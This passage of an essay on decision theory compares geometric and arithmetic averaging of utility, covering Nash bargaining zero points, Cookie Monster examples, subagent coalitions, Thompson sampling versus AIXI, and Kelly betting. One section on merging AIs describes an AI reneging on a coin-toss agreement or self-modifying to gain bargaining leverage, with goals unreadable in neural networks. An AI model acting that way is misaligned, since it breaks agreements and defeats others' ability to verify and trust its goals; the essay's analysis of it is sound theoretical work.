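Harwood compares this to Derek Parfit's complaint about average utilitarianism, that research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to whether we should have children. In partial defence, he argues that a conservationist may reasonably take more risks with a colony of rare parrots after learning of a second colony, and that a hundred deaths seem worse if the dead are the last humans. This is plausible, but it doesn't support the geometric average in particular because, as he acknowledges, an ordinary expected utility maximizer whose utility is nonlinear in the number of lives will also be sensitive to the background.

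### What each party gets without a deal

Andrew Critch (2022) points out in *«Boundaries», Part 1* that the disagreement point is difficult to use as the zero because what happens after talks fail depends on what people did during them. For example, someone who receives an ordinary bad offer goes home, but may go to the police if threatened. Nash wrote about this problem in 1953.

Each party can gain by moving the zero point. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing 100 dollars, value money linearly, and have fallbacks of a and b dollars if they make no deal. As long as a deal can benefit both, the Nash solution gives Ann 50 + (a − b)/2. Each dollar she adds to her own fallback, or credibly threatens to take from Ben's, raises her share by 50 cents. *BATNAs in negotiation*, an article on negotiation practice, criticizes the usual description of a fallback as independent of the other side, because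 in many relationships the two fallbacks depend on each other.

Critch proposes anchoring the fallback in boundaries, such as a skin, a fence or a national border, behind which a party can retreat and use what it has. If a boundary can't protect itself, a social convention may protect it, or the parties may be ones who would have agreed to respect it before knowing their own positions. Garrabrant also mentions boundaries as a possible source of zeros. They seem most useful where people already respect them. In a war, as Critch notes, the boundaries are much of what the parties are fighting about. Vladimir Nesov suggested in a comment that the parties might then bargain over the fallbacks as well, with each failure leading to a more hostile round. It would then be unclear which round provides the zero.

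With three parties, "no agreement" is ambiguous even if nobody would fight, because two of them can still make a deal without the third. The idea is stranger within a single agent, because a moral theory has no separate situation to return to without an agreement, and the fallback for an empirical hypothesis can change with what the agent has observed.

### The worst outcome

If a utility function is bounded, one can set the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1, so that no value is negative. Garrabrant's formal definition of geometric rationality assumes that utilities lie in an interval, and one reader of *The Geometric Expectation* thought that boundedness solved the problem of negative values. Another asked how far to shift the utilities.

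Suppose "worst" means the worst available option, and let the two numbers in X and Y be Ann's and Ben's utilities. If someone discovers another option that is 12 units below the old zero for both of them, all their utilities rise by 12, and Ann and Ben switch from Y to X, even though neither would choose the new option. The rule also gives a person whose worst option is a dull holiday the same veto as a person whose worst option is death.

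Lists of available options are unreliable because a modeller can leave some out. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* describes Alice and Bob sharing out some tokens when both would do better if Bob took them all and paid Alice, but the modeller had not listed payments as an option.

If "worst" means the worst conceivable outcome, adding new options no longer changes the zero. But the zero may then be so far below ordinary life that G and E rank nearly all options the same way.

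### Nobody having anything

One can also imagine people behind a veil of ignorance, before they know who they will be or own anything. If they are dividing a windfall, such as Ann and Ben's prize, having none of it is a natural zero. But if they are dividing chores, having none is the best outcome, and every assignment falls below zero.

Even in Carlsmith's example, where nobody knows who will be saved, "nothing" could mean that nobody in the group of a thousand survives or that nobody anywhere does. Harwood adds a million people whom the choice does not affect. The geometric average of the number of people alive is then 1,000,001 if one person is saved for certain and about 1,000,010 for the 1% chance of saving the thousand, so a plain geometric rule now favors the gamble instead of the certain rescue.

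### Wealth and welfare

Harwood's essay explores maximizing the geometric expectation of utility without endorsing it. The appeal is mostly its caution. An agent offered a 51% chance of a second populated earth and a 49% chance of losing this one accepts under E and refuses under G. G also makes an agent less willing to take risks for tiny chances of enormous rewards. By Harwood's formula, an agent with 100 units of utility who is asked to risk 10 of them for a 1% chance of a gain will accept if the gain exceeds 990 under E, or about 3.4 million under G. But much of this caution depends on where zero is set. If the agent starts with 10,000 units instead of 100, the gain needs to exceed only about 1,041 under G.

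Harwood concluded that maximizing E means fanatically pursuing high utility, that maximizing G means fanatically avoiding zero, and that neither is better. A commenter replied that the geometric average suits wealth, where losing everything is much worse than doubling is good, and that the arithmetic average suits welfare and strength of desire, which seem to have no lowest value.

This reply identifies what a geometric average needs, which is a meaningful zero that is also a floor. The wealth of someone who cannot borrow has both. Welfare may have a meaningful zero, at a life neither good nor bad, but suffering can take welfare below it. The worst outcome on a list is a floor but not a meaningful zero. The reply doesn't refute Nash bargaining, though. Nash bargaining multiplies the parties' gains over a fallback, and those gains have a floor at zero because each party can refuse a deal that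 would leave them worse off.

A second exchange was about whether the average is a separate choice. A commenter imagined giving a robot that acts on their behalf numbers for how good various outcomes are. They would first want to know how the robot averages, because they would write different numbers for each method, so one might as well settle on E. Harwood answered that E with finite numbers cannot express some preferences, such as wanting to avoid a certain state at all costs. He is right, but that preference is also what makes a zero so troublesome.

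### What the zero decides

Garrabrant was more hopeful about zeros at the start of his series than at the end, a month later, when they were the one flaw he singled out. In the first post he listed three things one might need to combine people's utilities: the probability of being each person, the zero of each person's scale, and its unit. Adding and multiplying both require the probabilities, but adding also requires the units, while multiplying requires the zeros. He thought the probabilities and zeros were more tractable than the units, on which he "got nothing".

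When averaging utility across people, a group has a reason to multiply if it has a secure fallback to use as the zero but no common unit. If it has a common unit but can't agree on a fallback, it has a reason to add. The case for multiplying is weaker for one person's utility across possible worlds, where the unit is already common and adding needs no zero. Anyone who calls the geometric average principled must also defend a particular zero on grounds other than liking the results, because moving the zero can make an uneven gamble worth anything from its worst outcome to almost its arithmetic average.

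## Averaging across people and subagents

The case for averaging geometrically is strongest when the values belong to different people who can each refuse a deal. Garrabrant opens his series with this situation and later extends the argument to the parts of a single person.

### Not knowing who one is

His argument uses the veil of ignorance. Someone behind the veil doesn't know who they are, and also doesn't know how things will go for each person they might be. A utilitarian averages arithmetically over both. An egalitarian, in Garrabrant's sense, works out each person's expected utility and then makes the lowest one as high as possible. Nash bargaining starts from the same expected utilities but takes a geometric average of them:

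Π (E[Uᵢ] − dᵢ)^wᵢ

Here dᵢ is person i's fallback and wᵢ is the probability of being person i.

People with larger weights get larger shares. Suppose Ann and Ben again have one prize to allot, going without is worth 0, and the chooser is twice as likely to be Ann as Ben. If Ann gets the prize with probability p, the score is p^(2/3) × (1 − p)^(1/3), which is largest at p = 2/3. More generally, when people divide something that each values in proportion to the amount, each person's share equals their weight. A company could apply the same rule by giving each voting share one factor in the product.

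This limits what a utility monster can take. Suppose ten people with equal weights divide 100 cookies, and one of them, whom Garrabrant calls Cookie Monster, gets a million times as much utility per cookie as anyone else. Maximizing the sum of utilities gives him all 100. Egalitarianism has a similar problem with Oscar the Grouch, who gets only a billionth of the normal utility from a cookie. Oscar is the worst off until he has nearly all the cookies, so an egalitarian keeps giving him more. Maximizing the product gives Cookie Monster 10 cookies and Oscar 10, because rescaling one person's utility doesn't change how the product ranks the possible divisions.

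The shape of a person's utility still matters, because people whose utility flattens out sooner do worse under Nash bargaining. If one of the ten has utility equal to the square root of his number of cookies, he gets about 5 and the others get about 10.5 each. This happens even if nobody lies or makes threats.

Garrabrant also uses the product to reconcile the utilitarian with the egalitarian. Take the option that maximizes it, and choose each person's unit so that their expected gain under that option is exactly 1. Now consider moving a small probability ε from this option to any other, under which the gains are u₁, u₂ and so on. To first order, the logarithm of the score changes by

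ε × Σ wᵢ(uᵢ − 1)

This can't be positive because the original option was the best, so no option has a weighted average gain above 1. The original option therefore maximizes the utilitarian's average. It also maximizes the lowest gain, because an option that gave everyone a gain above 1 would have an average above 1.

The result is elegant, but its units come from the bargain. They may change when the available options change, even though nobody has learned anything about how much Ann's happiness matters compared with Ben's.

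### Probability of being someone, or power over them

One can read wᵢ as the chance of being person i or as person i's bargaining power, and these can differ. Suppose 99.99% of all agents are machines that want paperclips and feel nothing. In one version, they have as much power as anyone else, and in another they are locked in a box. A commenter on Garrabrant's first post thought that many people would see a reason to make paperclips in the first version but not the second. Locking up the machines doesn't change their weights if the weights are chances of being each agent. Weighting by bargaining power gives the locked-up machines no weight, but it also gives no weight to powerless people.

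On the bargaining reading, someone who knows who they are should accept the product because they need the other party's help, and the other party won't give it without getting something in return. The veil offers a moral reason instead, and it requires an account of where the probabilities come from. Garrabrant rejects counting everyone equally, since people may exist "to different extents", especially possible future people.

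Ignoring units also has a drawback when people really differ in how much they stand to gain. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing ten tokens, each worth 1 dollar to her and 9 dollars to him, and neither gets anything if they disagree. Maximizing the product of their gains gives them five tokens each, worth 5 dollars to Alice and 45 to Bob. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* argues that payments supply the missing information, because they reveal the rate at which the parties can trade one person's satisfaction for the other's. If Bob can pay, he takes all ten tokens, worth 90 dollars to him, and the Nash solution has him hand Alice 45. The tokens now go to the person who values them most, although in this example Alice gets the whole improvement.

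Garrabrant accepts that a group should maximize the sum if its members can transfer utility freely at a fixed rate. He argues for the geometric average in cases involving goods for which no adequate compensation exists.

### Two AIs that would agree only to a lottery

A group that maximizes the product isn't an expected utility maximizer, because it can strictly prefer a coin toss to either of its outcomes. The same problem had come up fourteen years earlier in a discussion of artificial agents. Wei Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008) compared AIs that want to cooperate with companies that can either trade or merge. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each has private information. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to keep managers and staff working for the owners. Dai suspected that merging would be much more attractive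 to AIs than to companies, because two AIs could build a third and hand everything over to it.

Later that year Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, noticed a difficulty. In Dai's example, one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples. Each gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favorite item, and 0 otherwise. At most one of them can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or take half the universe each.

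Suppose the merged AI would succeed with probability 0.9 at making paperclips and 0.8 at making staples. If it maximizes the sum of the two utilities, it makes paperclips, and the staple AI, foreseeing this, refuses to merge. Changing the weights only changes which AI refuses, except at the one ratio where the two goals score the same. At that ratio, the merged AI is indifferent between tossing a coin and pursuing either goal outright. If it instead maximizes the product of the two utilities, with both fallbacks at 0, it tosses a fair coin, which gives the paperclip AI a 45% chance of success and the staple AI 40%.

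Dai thought that each AI should insist on a chance near 50%. A reader asked whether the chance should depend on who would win a war, and in Nash bargaining it does. If war would give the paperclip AI a 50% chance of success and the staple AI 20%, then under the best lottery, paperclips are chosen about 65% of the time. The AIs' chances of success are then about 59% and 28%, both higher than in a war.

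Dai concluded that two rational AIs may agree to merge only into an irrational one, and that the definition of rationality needs widening. Another reader proposed a simpler solution, in which the AIs hand over their power, toss a coin they both trust, and then build an ordinary expected utility maximizer with the winner's utility function.

This works for more than paperclips and staples. If the parties can use lotteries, the pairs of expected utilities they can reach form a convex set, and every efficient pair maximizes some weighted sum of the two utilities. The weights determine a single deal where the edge of the set is curved, but several deals tie where it is straight, as it is here, and the parties can choose among those with a coin toss beforehand. So Dai's case shows that the two parties together have preferences that no expected utility maximizer has, but it doesn't show that they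 must build a machine with such preferences.

The simple solution assumes that the loser of the toss will keep the agreement. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher who works on theories of agency, objects that the loser gets nothing from doing so. One proposed safeguard is for each AI to let the other supervise its replacement by a new version with known source code. Ngo answers that this doesn't help if the code is a neural network whose goals nobody can read. Even if the goals were readable, an AI could manipulate the outcome by turning itself into one that really would be furious without its share before bargaining.

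Dai's other example is about beliefs. Two AIs find a safe with a combination lock. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which either AI could otherwise spend on something worth 2 units of utility, and the contents are worth 3. Each is 90% sure of a different combination. Separately, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying its combination, so it goes ahead. A merged AI that averages their probabilities would give each combination a 45% chance and expect only 1.35 from trying it. It would leave the safe alone, so the two AIs refuse to merge.

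Suppose we calculate each AI's expected value from its own beliefs and multiply the two values. Trying both combinations then scores 2.7 × 2.7 = 7.29, while leaving the safe alone scores 2 × 2 = 4. The AIs would accept a merger on those terms. But at most one combination is right, so if whoever opens the safe keeps the contents, the pair gives up 4 units to gain at most 3. They agree only because at least one of them is badly overconfident, and in this case averaging their beliefs arithmetically leads to the more sensible choice.

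### What counts as one person

Maximizing the product of people's utilities keeps any one person from being sacrificed for the others, but it doesn't protect the parts of whatever it counts as one person. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carol divide 12 loaves, with equal weights and utilities proportional to loaves. If they count as three separate units, each gets 4. If Ann and Ben count as one family, with their combined weight and the arithmetic average of their utilities, the family gets 8 and Carol still gets 4. But if Ben gets even 1% more utility per loaf than Ann, all 8 go to him.

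Garrabrant endorses letting some of his subagents exploit each other in some situations but not others, and says the same of his family, his country, his species and even his branch of the quantum multiverse. He calls where to draw the boundary a hard question and relates it to personal autonomy. He describes an expanding circle of exploitation, analogous to the expanding circle of moral concern, which one might want to be large eventually but small while still learning.

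Economists have also studied how much weight groups such as families and countries should get. Suppose Ann and Ben bargain with Carol as a group, but multiply their gains within the group so that neither exploits the other. *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure* (Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, 2007) analyzes a rule that raises each person's gain to the power of 1 over the size of their group. Carol's exponent is then 1, while Ann and Ben have 1/2 each. Carol gets 6 loaves and Ann and Ben get 3 each, one fewer than each would get if they bargained separately.

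Harsanyi had noticed this effect by 1977. The usual explanation is that people who join a group trade their separate rights to talk for a single one. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, changed a model of negotiations so that a group's chance of making the proposal grows in proportion to its membership. In a three-person example, two members who each lost 1/96 of a unit by joining under the original model each gained 3/96 under the changed one.

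*Bargaining among Groups* (Chae and Moulin, 2004) derives a family of rules from axioms. Each rule gives a group of size c bargaining power proportional to c^α, for some constant α ≥ 0. If α is 0, all groups count equally, and Carol gets 6 loaves. If α is 1, all people count equally, and she gets 4. If α is 1/2, she gets about 5.

The identity reading favors α = 1, because the chance of being someone in a group is the sum of the chances of being each member. Forming groups therefore can't change how much weight people get. The bargaining reading doesn't guarantee this, and real unions and federations presumably form partly because membership changes what their members can get.

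### Groups that bargain with groups

People form companies and countries, and a person may also consist of parts with their own goals, so a single theory covering every level would be convenient. *Hierarchical Agency* calls for a formalism in which the objects at every level are of the same type. A formalism in which agents vote and produce a contract would not qualify, because a contract isn't an agent.

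On its own, the geometric average passes this test, because nested geometric averages collapse into one, as long as each person's weight is their weight in the group times the group's weight. The trouble comes from the disagreement points. Let B be the product of the gains in one society and C the product in another, and let b and c be the values of these products if the two societies don't cooperate. If the societies now use Nash bargaining with each other, they maximize

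(B − b) × (C − c) = BC − cB − bC + bc

One large bargain among all the members would maximize only BC. The last term is constant, so it doesn't affect the choice, but the two cross terms can change it.

Suppose two societies have two members each, and the four people can divide 12 loaves if the societies cooperate. If they don't, the first society can give each of its members 2 loaves and the second can give its members nothing. Someone who leaves their society gets nothing. A single bargain among all four people gives everyone 3 loaves. The two-level bargain maximizes (x² − 4) × y², where x and y are the loaves per member in each society and x + y = 6. Members of the first society then get about 3.56 loaves each, and members of the second get about 2.44.

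Even taking the square root affects the answer. Within a single society, the product of two gains and their geometric mean rank all options the same way, so either can serve as the society's score. But subtracting a fallback from the geometric mean gives (x − 2) × y, and the answer becomes 4 loaves and 2. Nash's formula requires a utility function whose differences are meaningful, and a society of this kind has only a ranking of lotteries. So the parties to the higher bargain differ in type from the parties to the lower one.

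One could define everybody's fallback as what they would get entirely alone. That restores the single large bargain but ignores that the first society can walk away as a group. Ray and Vohra (2025) consider the general problem, in which groups of two or more can block an agreement, and find that economists have no widely applicable account of how the parties would divide the gains. A theory of agents inside agents needs such an account at every level.

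Another difficulty is choosing the smallest units. In Garrabrant's scheme these are ordinary expected utility maximizers, so the scheme contains two kinds of agent. One can try to use products at every level by starting with units that only count something, such as coins or bananas, because counts have a natural zero. A product can also represent goals that call for a particular amount instead of as much as possible. If one unit's score is a body's temperature T in degrees Fahrenheit and another's is 197.2 − T, their product is largest at 98.6. The scheme breaks down above 197.2 or below 0, where one of the scores is negative. The more general objection is Garrabrant's own warning that an agent with very small clusters may never really maximize.

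### Coalitions inside one agent

Ngo wants a theory that is the same at every scale. He proposes treating agents as coalitions of subagents that cooperate and compete, each itself a coalition. He is dissatisfied with weighted sums for much the same reasons as Dai, and adds that parties usually can't foresee every decision they will face. He would therefore have subagents bargain over procedures instead of outcomes. He tentatively suggests prediction markets for settling beliefs, auctions for choosing actions and votes for settling values. He thinks solutions like Nash's should still apply in principle to the choice of procedures.

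For the votes, he favors random ballots, where each option's chance of winning equals the share of voters who like it best. Maximizing the product gives exactly these probabilities if every voter cares only about their favorite, but not if a good compromise is available. If Ann and Ben each value their own favorite at 1, the other's at 0 and a third option at 0.8, a random ballot gives each an expected value of 0.5, while maximizing the product selects the third option and gives each 0.8.

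The later paper *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) does find a form of geometric averaging that stays consistent across changes of scale. It models an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, which represents both its predictions and its preferences. The value an agent places on an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome. A group's distribution is the weighted geometric average of its members' distributions, rescaled to add up to 1. Replacing a member with subagents leaves the group's distribution unchanged if the subagents' geometric average equals the member's distribution and their weights add up to the member's weight. Forming the group requires no subtraction, so no cross terms arise. A fallback is needed only afterwards, to judge whether a member is better off than it would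 be if its own distribution prevailed.

Suppose two agents each give probability 0.7 to outcome A. One gives 0.299 to B and 0.001 to C, and the other swaps those two probabilities. Each agent values an outcome at the natural log of the probability it gives that outcome. The geometric average of their probabilities gives A about 0.95, which raises each agent's expected value from −0.62 under its own probabilities to −0.53. The arithmetic average leaves A at 0.7 and gives B and C 0.15 each, which lowers each agent's expected value to −1.47. Lee and colleagues prove that, in this model, an arithmetic average can never make one agent better off without making another worse off. They compare it to picking a dictator at random, as a random ballot does. A geometric average can make every agent better off, but only if there are at least three possible outcomes, and for some sets of agents no weights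 achieve this.

They also prove that a member can gain from joining a group while one of its subagents loses. An agent might gladly join a hardworking team even though the part of it that wants sleep would be better off outside. The arithmetic of the average carries over from level to level, but a member's consent doesn't imply the consent of its subagents. Since the need for consent was a main reason for multiplying, this is a serious gap in the analogy between a person and a society.

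Other critics doubt that the levels are alike at all. A simple chess program can have a goal and plan for it without any subagents. In living things, the parts of one body survive and reproduce together or not at all, so evolution favors cooperation among them much more strongly than among separate animals. If so, the individual is a special level, and there is some reason to put the boundary between the two averages there, because parts that share a fate need less protection from each other. People with internal conflicts may disagree, especially if they value something more than their own survival.

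### Goals that need each other

Apart from fairness, another reason to multiply is that a person's success may require every subagent to succeed. A reader of Garrabrant's series imagined someone who needs two missing pieces to finish a puzzle, with one subagent looking for each. If each subagent scores a plan by the chance that it will find that subagent's piece, and the chances are independent, the chance of finishing the puzzle is the product of the two scores. Parts of a person may often be related like this. For example, a body needs both food and water, and extra food won't make up for having no water.

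Subagents can also have unequal weights. Suppose two subagents aim to cover as much of a cube as possible. One is responsible for length and covers 0.4 of it, and the other is responsible for width and height and covers 0.9 of each. Together they cover 0.4 × 0.9² of the volume, or about a third. The second subagent's exponent is twice the first's because it is responsible for two dimensions.

However, this argument doesn't support Garrabrant's order of averaging. Suppose there is time to search only one room. In the attic, each piece turns up with probability 0.4, independently of the other. The study is known to contain only the first piece, and the kitchen only the second. Searching the attic gives the subagents expected scores of 0.4 each, with a product of 0.16. Tossing a coin between the study and the kitchen gives them 0.5 each, with a product of 0.25, so an agent that takes the expectations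 first tosses the coin. It then always finds just one piece and never finishes the puzzle. To get the right answer, it has to multiply the scores within each possible result, where the product is 1 if both pieces turn up and 0 otherwise, and then average over chance. That makes it an ordinary expected utility maximizer, and it searches the attic.

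## Averaging across empirical hypotheses

Garrabrant proposes that an agent should average geometrically across its hypotheses about the world, mainly because an agent that averages arithmetically may never discover that it is wrong. People's ability to refuse a deal that gives them nothing is a good reason to multiply their gains, but that reason doesn't apply to empirical hypotheses, and ignoring a hypothesis wrongs nobody.

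### Three decision rules

In his model, an agent chooses an act each day and then observes a reward. It looks only one day ahead. Each hypothesis h gives the probabilities of the possible rewards for every act, and the agent updates its probabilities for the hypotheses by Bayes' rule. Let p(a) be the chance with which the agent takes act a, and m(h) the act with the highest expected reward if h is true. The agent can choose the chances p to maximize any of the following:

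- Full E: E over h of E over a of E[reward | h, a]
- Plurality: E over h of p(m(h))
- Thompson sampling: G over h of p(m(h))

Garrabrant calls the first rule "AIXI", after a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. The real AIXI plans ahead and has a prior over all computable environments. Under the second rule, the agent takes the act most likely to be best.

The third rule differs from the second only in its outer average, but it makes the agent randomize. Let p(a) be the probability that the agent takes act a, and let q(a) be the total probability of the hypotheses under which a is the best act. The score is then Π p(a)^q(a). As when Ann and Ben bargained over the chances of getting a prize, the product is largest when the shares equal the weights. So p(a) = q(a), and the agent takes each act with the probability that it is the best. Drawing a hypothesis at random, according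 to its current probability, and acting as if it were true gives the same behavior. Textbooks usually describe Thompson sampling this way.

Suppose there are two hypotheses and three acts:

| Act | Reward under H₁ (probability 0.6) | Reward under H₂ (probability 0.4) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 4 |

Full E selects B and plurality selects A. Thompson sampling takes A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time, for an expected reward of only 5.2. It never takes B, which is nearly as good as the best act under each hypothesis, because it counts only whether the agent takes the best act, not how much better that act is. The geometric average doesn't cause this, since taking G over the hypotheses' expected rewards would also select B.

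Ignoring the size of rewards also has an advantage. In Pascal's mugging, a very unlikely hypothesis determines what an expected reward maximizer does, because the reward would be enormous if the hypothesis were true. Under plurality, that hypothesis almost never affects the choice, and under Thompson sampling, it determines the act only with a probability equal to its own.

Full E gives the same answer however one divides the uncertainty into hypotheses, but the other two rules don't. Suppose an agent earns 1 for correctly guessing the toss of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If "heads has a chance of 0.6" is a single hypothesis, Thompson sampling always guesses heads and is right 60% of the time. If "this toss lands heads" and "this toss lands tails" are separate hypotheses, it guesses heads 60% of the time and is right only 52% of the time. More tosses won't help, because each one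 brings a new pair of hypotheses.

### Wolves in the forest

Garrabrant illustrates how averaging can prevent learning with a hypothesis that is right about everything except that it predicts wolves will eat anyone who takes a certain action. Suppose an agent chooses each day between walking along a road, which is worth 1, and walking through a forest, which is worth 2 if there are no wolves and 0 if there are. There are no wolves, but the agent starts with a probability of 0.6 that there are.

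Under full E, the forest is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the agent takes the road. It also takes the road under plurality. Both hypotheses make the same predictions about the road, so the agent's experience there never changes their probabilities, and it never enters the forest. Under Thompson sampling, the agent has a 0.4 probability of entering the forest each day until it first does so, and the probability that it still hasn't entered after ten days is about 0.6%. If it comes back safely, it rules out the wolves and always takes the forest from then on.

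If we instead combine the two hypotheses into one, "there are wolves with probability 0.6", the best act is to take the road, and Thompson sampling never enters the forest either. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) note a general version of this in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*. If the mixture of all the hypotheses is itself included as a hypothesis, with a prior probability near 1, Thompson sampling acts most of the time like an agent that maximizes expected reward.

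The usual remedy for too little exploration is to act at random with a small probability ε and maximize otherwise. The agent then learns that there are no wolves, but it never stops acting at random. Letting ε shrink doesn't reliably work, because the agent can miss rare events. Suppose ε is 1/t on day t, and a hypothesis predicts wolves only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The chance that the agent explores on none of those days is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, or about 0.29. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, add that if ε shrinks more slowly, the agent can still miss rarer events. Thompson sampling adjusts by itself, since it explores only while the hypotheses favor different actions.

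Part of the problem in the forest is that the agent looks only one day ahead. If meeting wolves made it lose no more than a day's reward, entering once would lose it an expected 0.2 today and gain it an expected 0.4 tomorrow, so an agent that maximized expected reward over just two days would go in. But foresight doesn't help if the feared loss is permanent. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved this for AIXI itself. For any computable policy, they construct a "dogmatic prior" that gives a weight of 1/(1 + ε) to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives it zero reward forever once it deviates. An ordinary mixture of environments gets the remaining weight. With rewards between 0 and 1, deviating is worth at most ε/(1 + ε). AIXI therefore keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than ε from it, and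 it never sees anything that would change the two weights. With ε = 0.01, it would follow a policy forever even if the policy yielded only 2% of the maximum reward.

Leike and colleagues proved that a version of Thompson sampling avoids this trap. Their agent draws an environment from its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that environment for a long stretch, and then draws again. If the agent considers countably many environments and gives the true one a positive prior probability, the expected gap between its value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero. The agent may still make infinitely many bad mistakes, provided they become rare enough. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still lists Thompson sampling as a remedy for AIXI's failures.

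The guarantee compares the agent with the best it can do from its current situation, even if that situation is already disastrous. Cohen and colleagues studied agents that are guaranteed to approach optimal behavior in every computable environment. They proved that, unless the true environment offers near-maximal reward forever, such an agent will eventually either destroy itself or lose any further opportunity to do so, which they call incapacitation. They propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and, in the limit, does at least as well as the mentor.

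Exploration can also lose a lot of reward when it isn't dangerous. Leike and colleagues describe a slot machine whose first arm always pays slightly less than 1. Of its n other arms, one pays 1 and the rest pay nothing. If n = 100 and the first arm pays 0.99, maximizing expected reward means always pulling the first arm, which loses 1 unit over 100 pulls compared with always pulling the best arm. Thompson sampling ignores the first arm and tries the others, losing about 50.

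So the wolves example supports Thompson sampling mainly where mistakes do little harm and an agent has reason to distrust its prior. An agent that really believes it has a 60% chance of being eaten is right, given that belief, to stay on the road.

### Kelly betting as fairness between possible selves

Garrabrant gives a different reason for averaging geometrically in *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority*. Someone with 100 dollars can bet any part of it, at even odds, on a coin that they think has a 60% chance of landing heads. Garrabrant treats their two possible future selves, one who sees heads and one who sees tails, as stakeholders in the decision. Betting all 100 dollars on heads maximizes expected wealth, but he describes this as seizing money from the tails-self. He would rather say that the heads-self owns 60 dollars and the tails-self owns 40. Each self bets all its money on the outcome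 in which it exists, and the two bets partly cancel, leaving a net bet of 20 dollars on heads.

This is exactly what Kelly betting recommends. If the chance of heads is p and the bettor stakes a fraction f of their wealth, the geometric expectation of wealth is proportional to

(1 + f)^p × (1 − f)^(1 − p)

Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), so f = 2p − 1. For p = 0.6, f = 0.2. The usual argument for Kelly betting concerns what happens over many bets, but Garrabrant's is meant to apply even to a single bet.

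Another advantage of the rule is that a group can bet as one person without changing its total bet. In Garrabrant's example, a friend with another 100 dollars thinks tails has a 90% chance and bets 80 on it. Together, the two have a net bet of 60 dollars on tails. A third person with 200 dollars thinks the other two are equally likely to be right, so she gives tails a 65% chance and also bets 60 dollars on it. If everyone instead bet all their money on the side they thought more likely, the first two bets would cancel, while the third person would bet 200 dollars on tails.

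The third person's bet still equals the net bet of the first two after a toss. If the coin lands heads, the first two have 120 and 20 dollars, and the third person has 140. By Bayes' rule, the third person now gives the first bettor's view of the coin odds of 6 to 1 over the second's, the same as the ratio of their wealth. On the next toss, the first two bet 24 dollars on heads and 16 on tails, and the third person bets 8 on heads. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, prove in general that bets among Kelly bettors redistribute wealth just as Bayes' rule redistributes probability.

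When the odds are unfair, the two selves waste money by betting against each other. Suppose a winning bet earns only 95 cents per dollar. Betting 60 dollars on heads and 40 on tails leaves the bettor with 117 dollars after heads and 78 after tails. Garrabrant has the two selves use Nash bargaining instead, with having no money as the zero point. They then bet about 17.90 dollars on heads and nothing on tails. This leaves 117 dollars after heads and about 82.10 after tails, so in this case the tails-self gets the whole improvement.

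The result depends heavily on the choice of zero, which is what each self gets if they can't agree. The natural outcome in that case would seem to be that nobody bets and both keep 100 dollars. Any bet then leaves one self worse off than disagreeing would, so the bargaining solution is not to bet. Garrabrant's argument works only if each self owns a share of the money in proportion to its probability and has nothing to fall back on. This is an assumption about fairness, and the fact that it reproduces a popular betting rule isn't an independent argument for it.

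### One coin, three different stakes

In Garrabrant's betting example, the bettor has one hypothesis about the coin and averages geometrically over heads and tails. In Thompson sampling, the geometric average is over hypotheses, and the expectation within each hypothesis is arithmetic. These two approaches can lead to very different bets.

Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 0.9 or 0.3, and a bettor thinks these are equally likely. The overall probability of heads is then 0.6. The bettor may stake a fraction f of their wealth on heads at even odds. If they start with wealth 1, they end up with 1 + f if the coin lands heads and 1 − f if it lands tails.

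If every average is arithmetic, the score is

0.6(1 + f) + 0.4(1 − f) = 1 + 0.2f

This rises with f, so the bettor stakes 100%. If every average is geometric, the two layers of uncertainty merge into one, and the Kelly formula gives a stake of 2 × 0.6 − 1, or 20%.

For G across the hypotheses and E within them, we first need the expected wealth under each hypothesis:

- If the chance is 0.9: 0.9(1 + f) + 0.1(1 − f) = 1 + 0.8f
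- If the chance is 0.3: 0.3(1 + f) + 0.7(1 − f) = 1 − 0.4f

The score is the square root of their product, and the product is 1 + 0.4f − 0.32f². Its derivative, 0.4 − 0.64f, is zero at f = 0.625, so the bettor stakes 62.5%.

The third stake depends on the hypotheses even if the overall probability stays at 0.6:

| Hypotheses about the chance of heads | Stake with G across and E within |
|---|---|
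| 0.6 for certain | 100% |
| 0.7 or 0.5, equally likely | 100% |
| 0.9 or 0.3, equally likely | 62.5% |
| 1 or 0.2, equally likely | 33.3% |
| 1 with probability 0.6, or 0 with probability 0.4 | 20% |

In every row, full E recommends 100% and full G recommends 20%. Someone who uses the nested rule must therefore decide what the hypotheses are, as well as how likely heads is. They can't choose the hypotheses by comparing scores, because merging hypotheses never lowers the score of a fixed bet.

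The nested rule also protects the bettor less than one might expect. If the first toss lands heads, the probability that the coin favors heads rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The bettor then stakes everything on the next toss, whereas a full Kelly bettor would stake half. The geometric average guards against having the wrong hypothesis, but not against bad luck when the hypothesis is right. Even if the bettor knew the chance of heads was 0.9, they would bet everything on each toss and lose it all at the first tails.

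### The smooth ambiguity model

Economists already had a model with this structure. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, rank an option by

E over π of φ(E[u | π])

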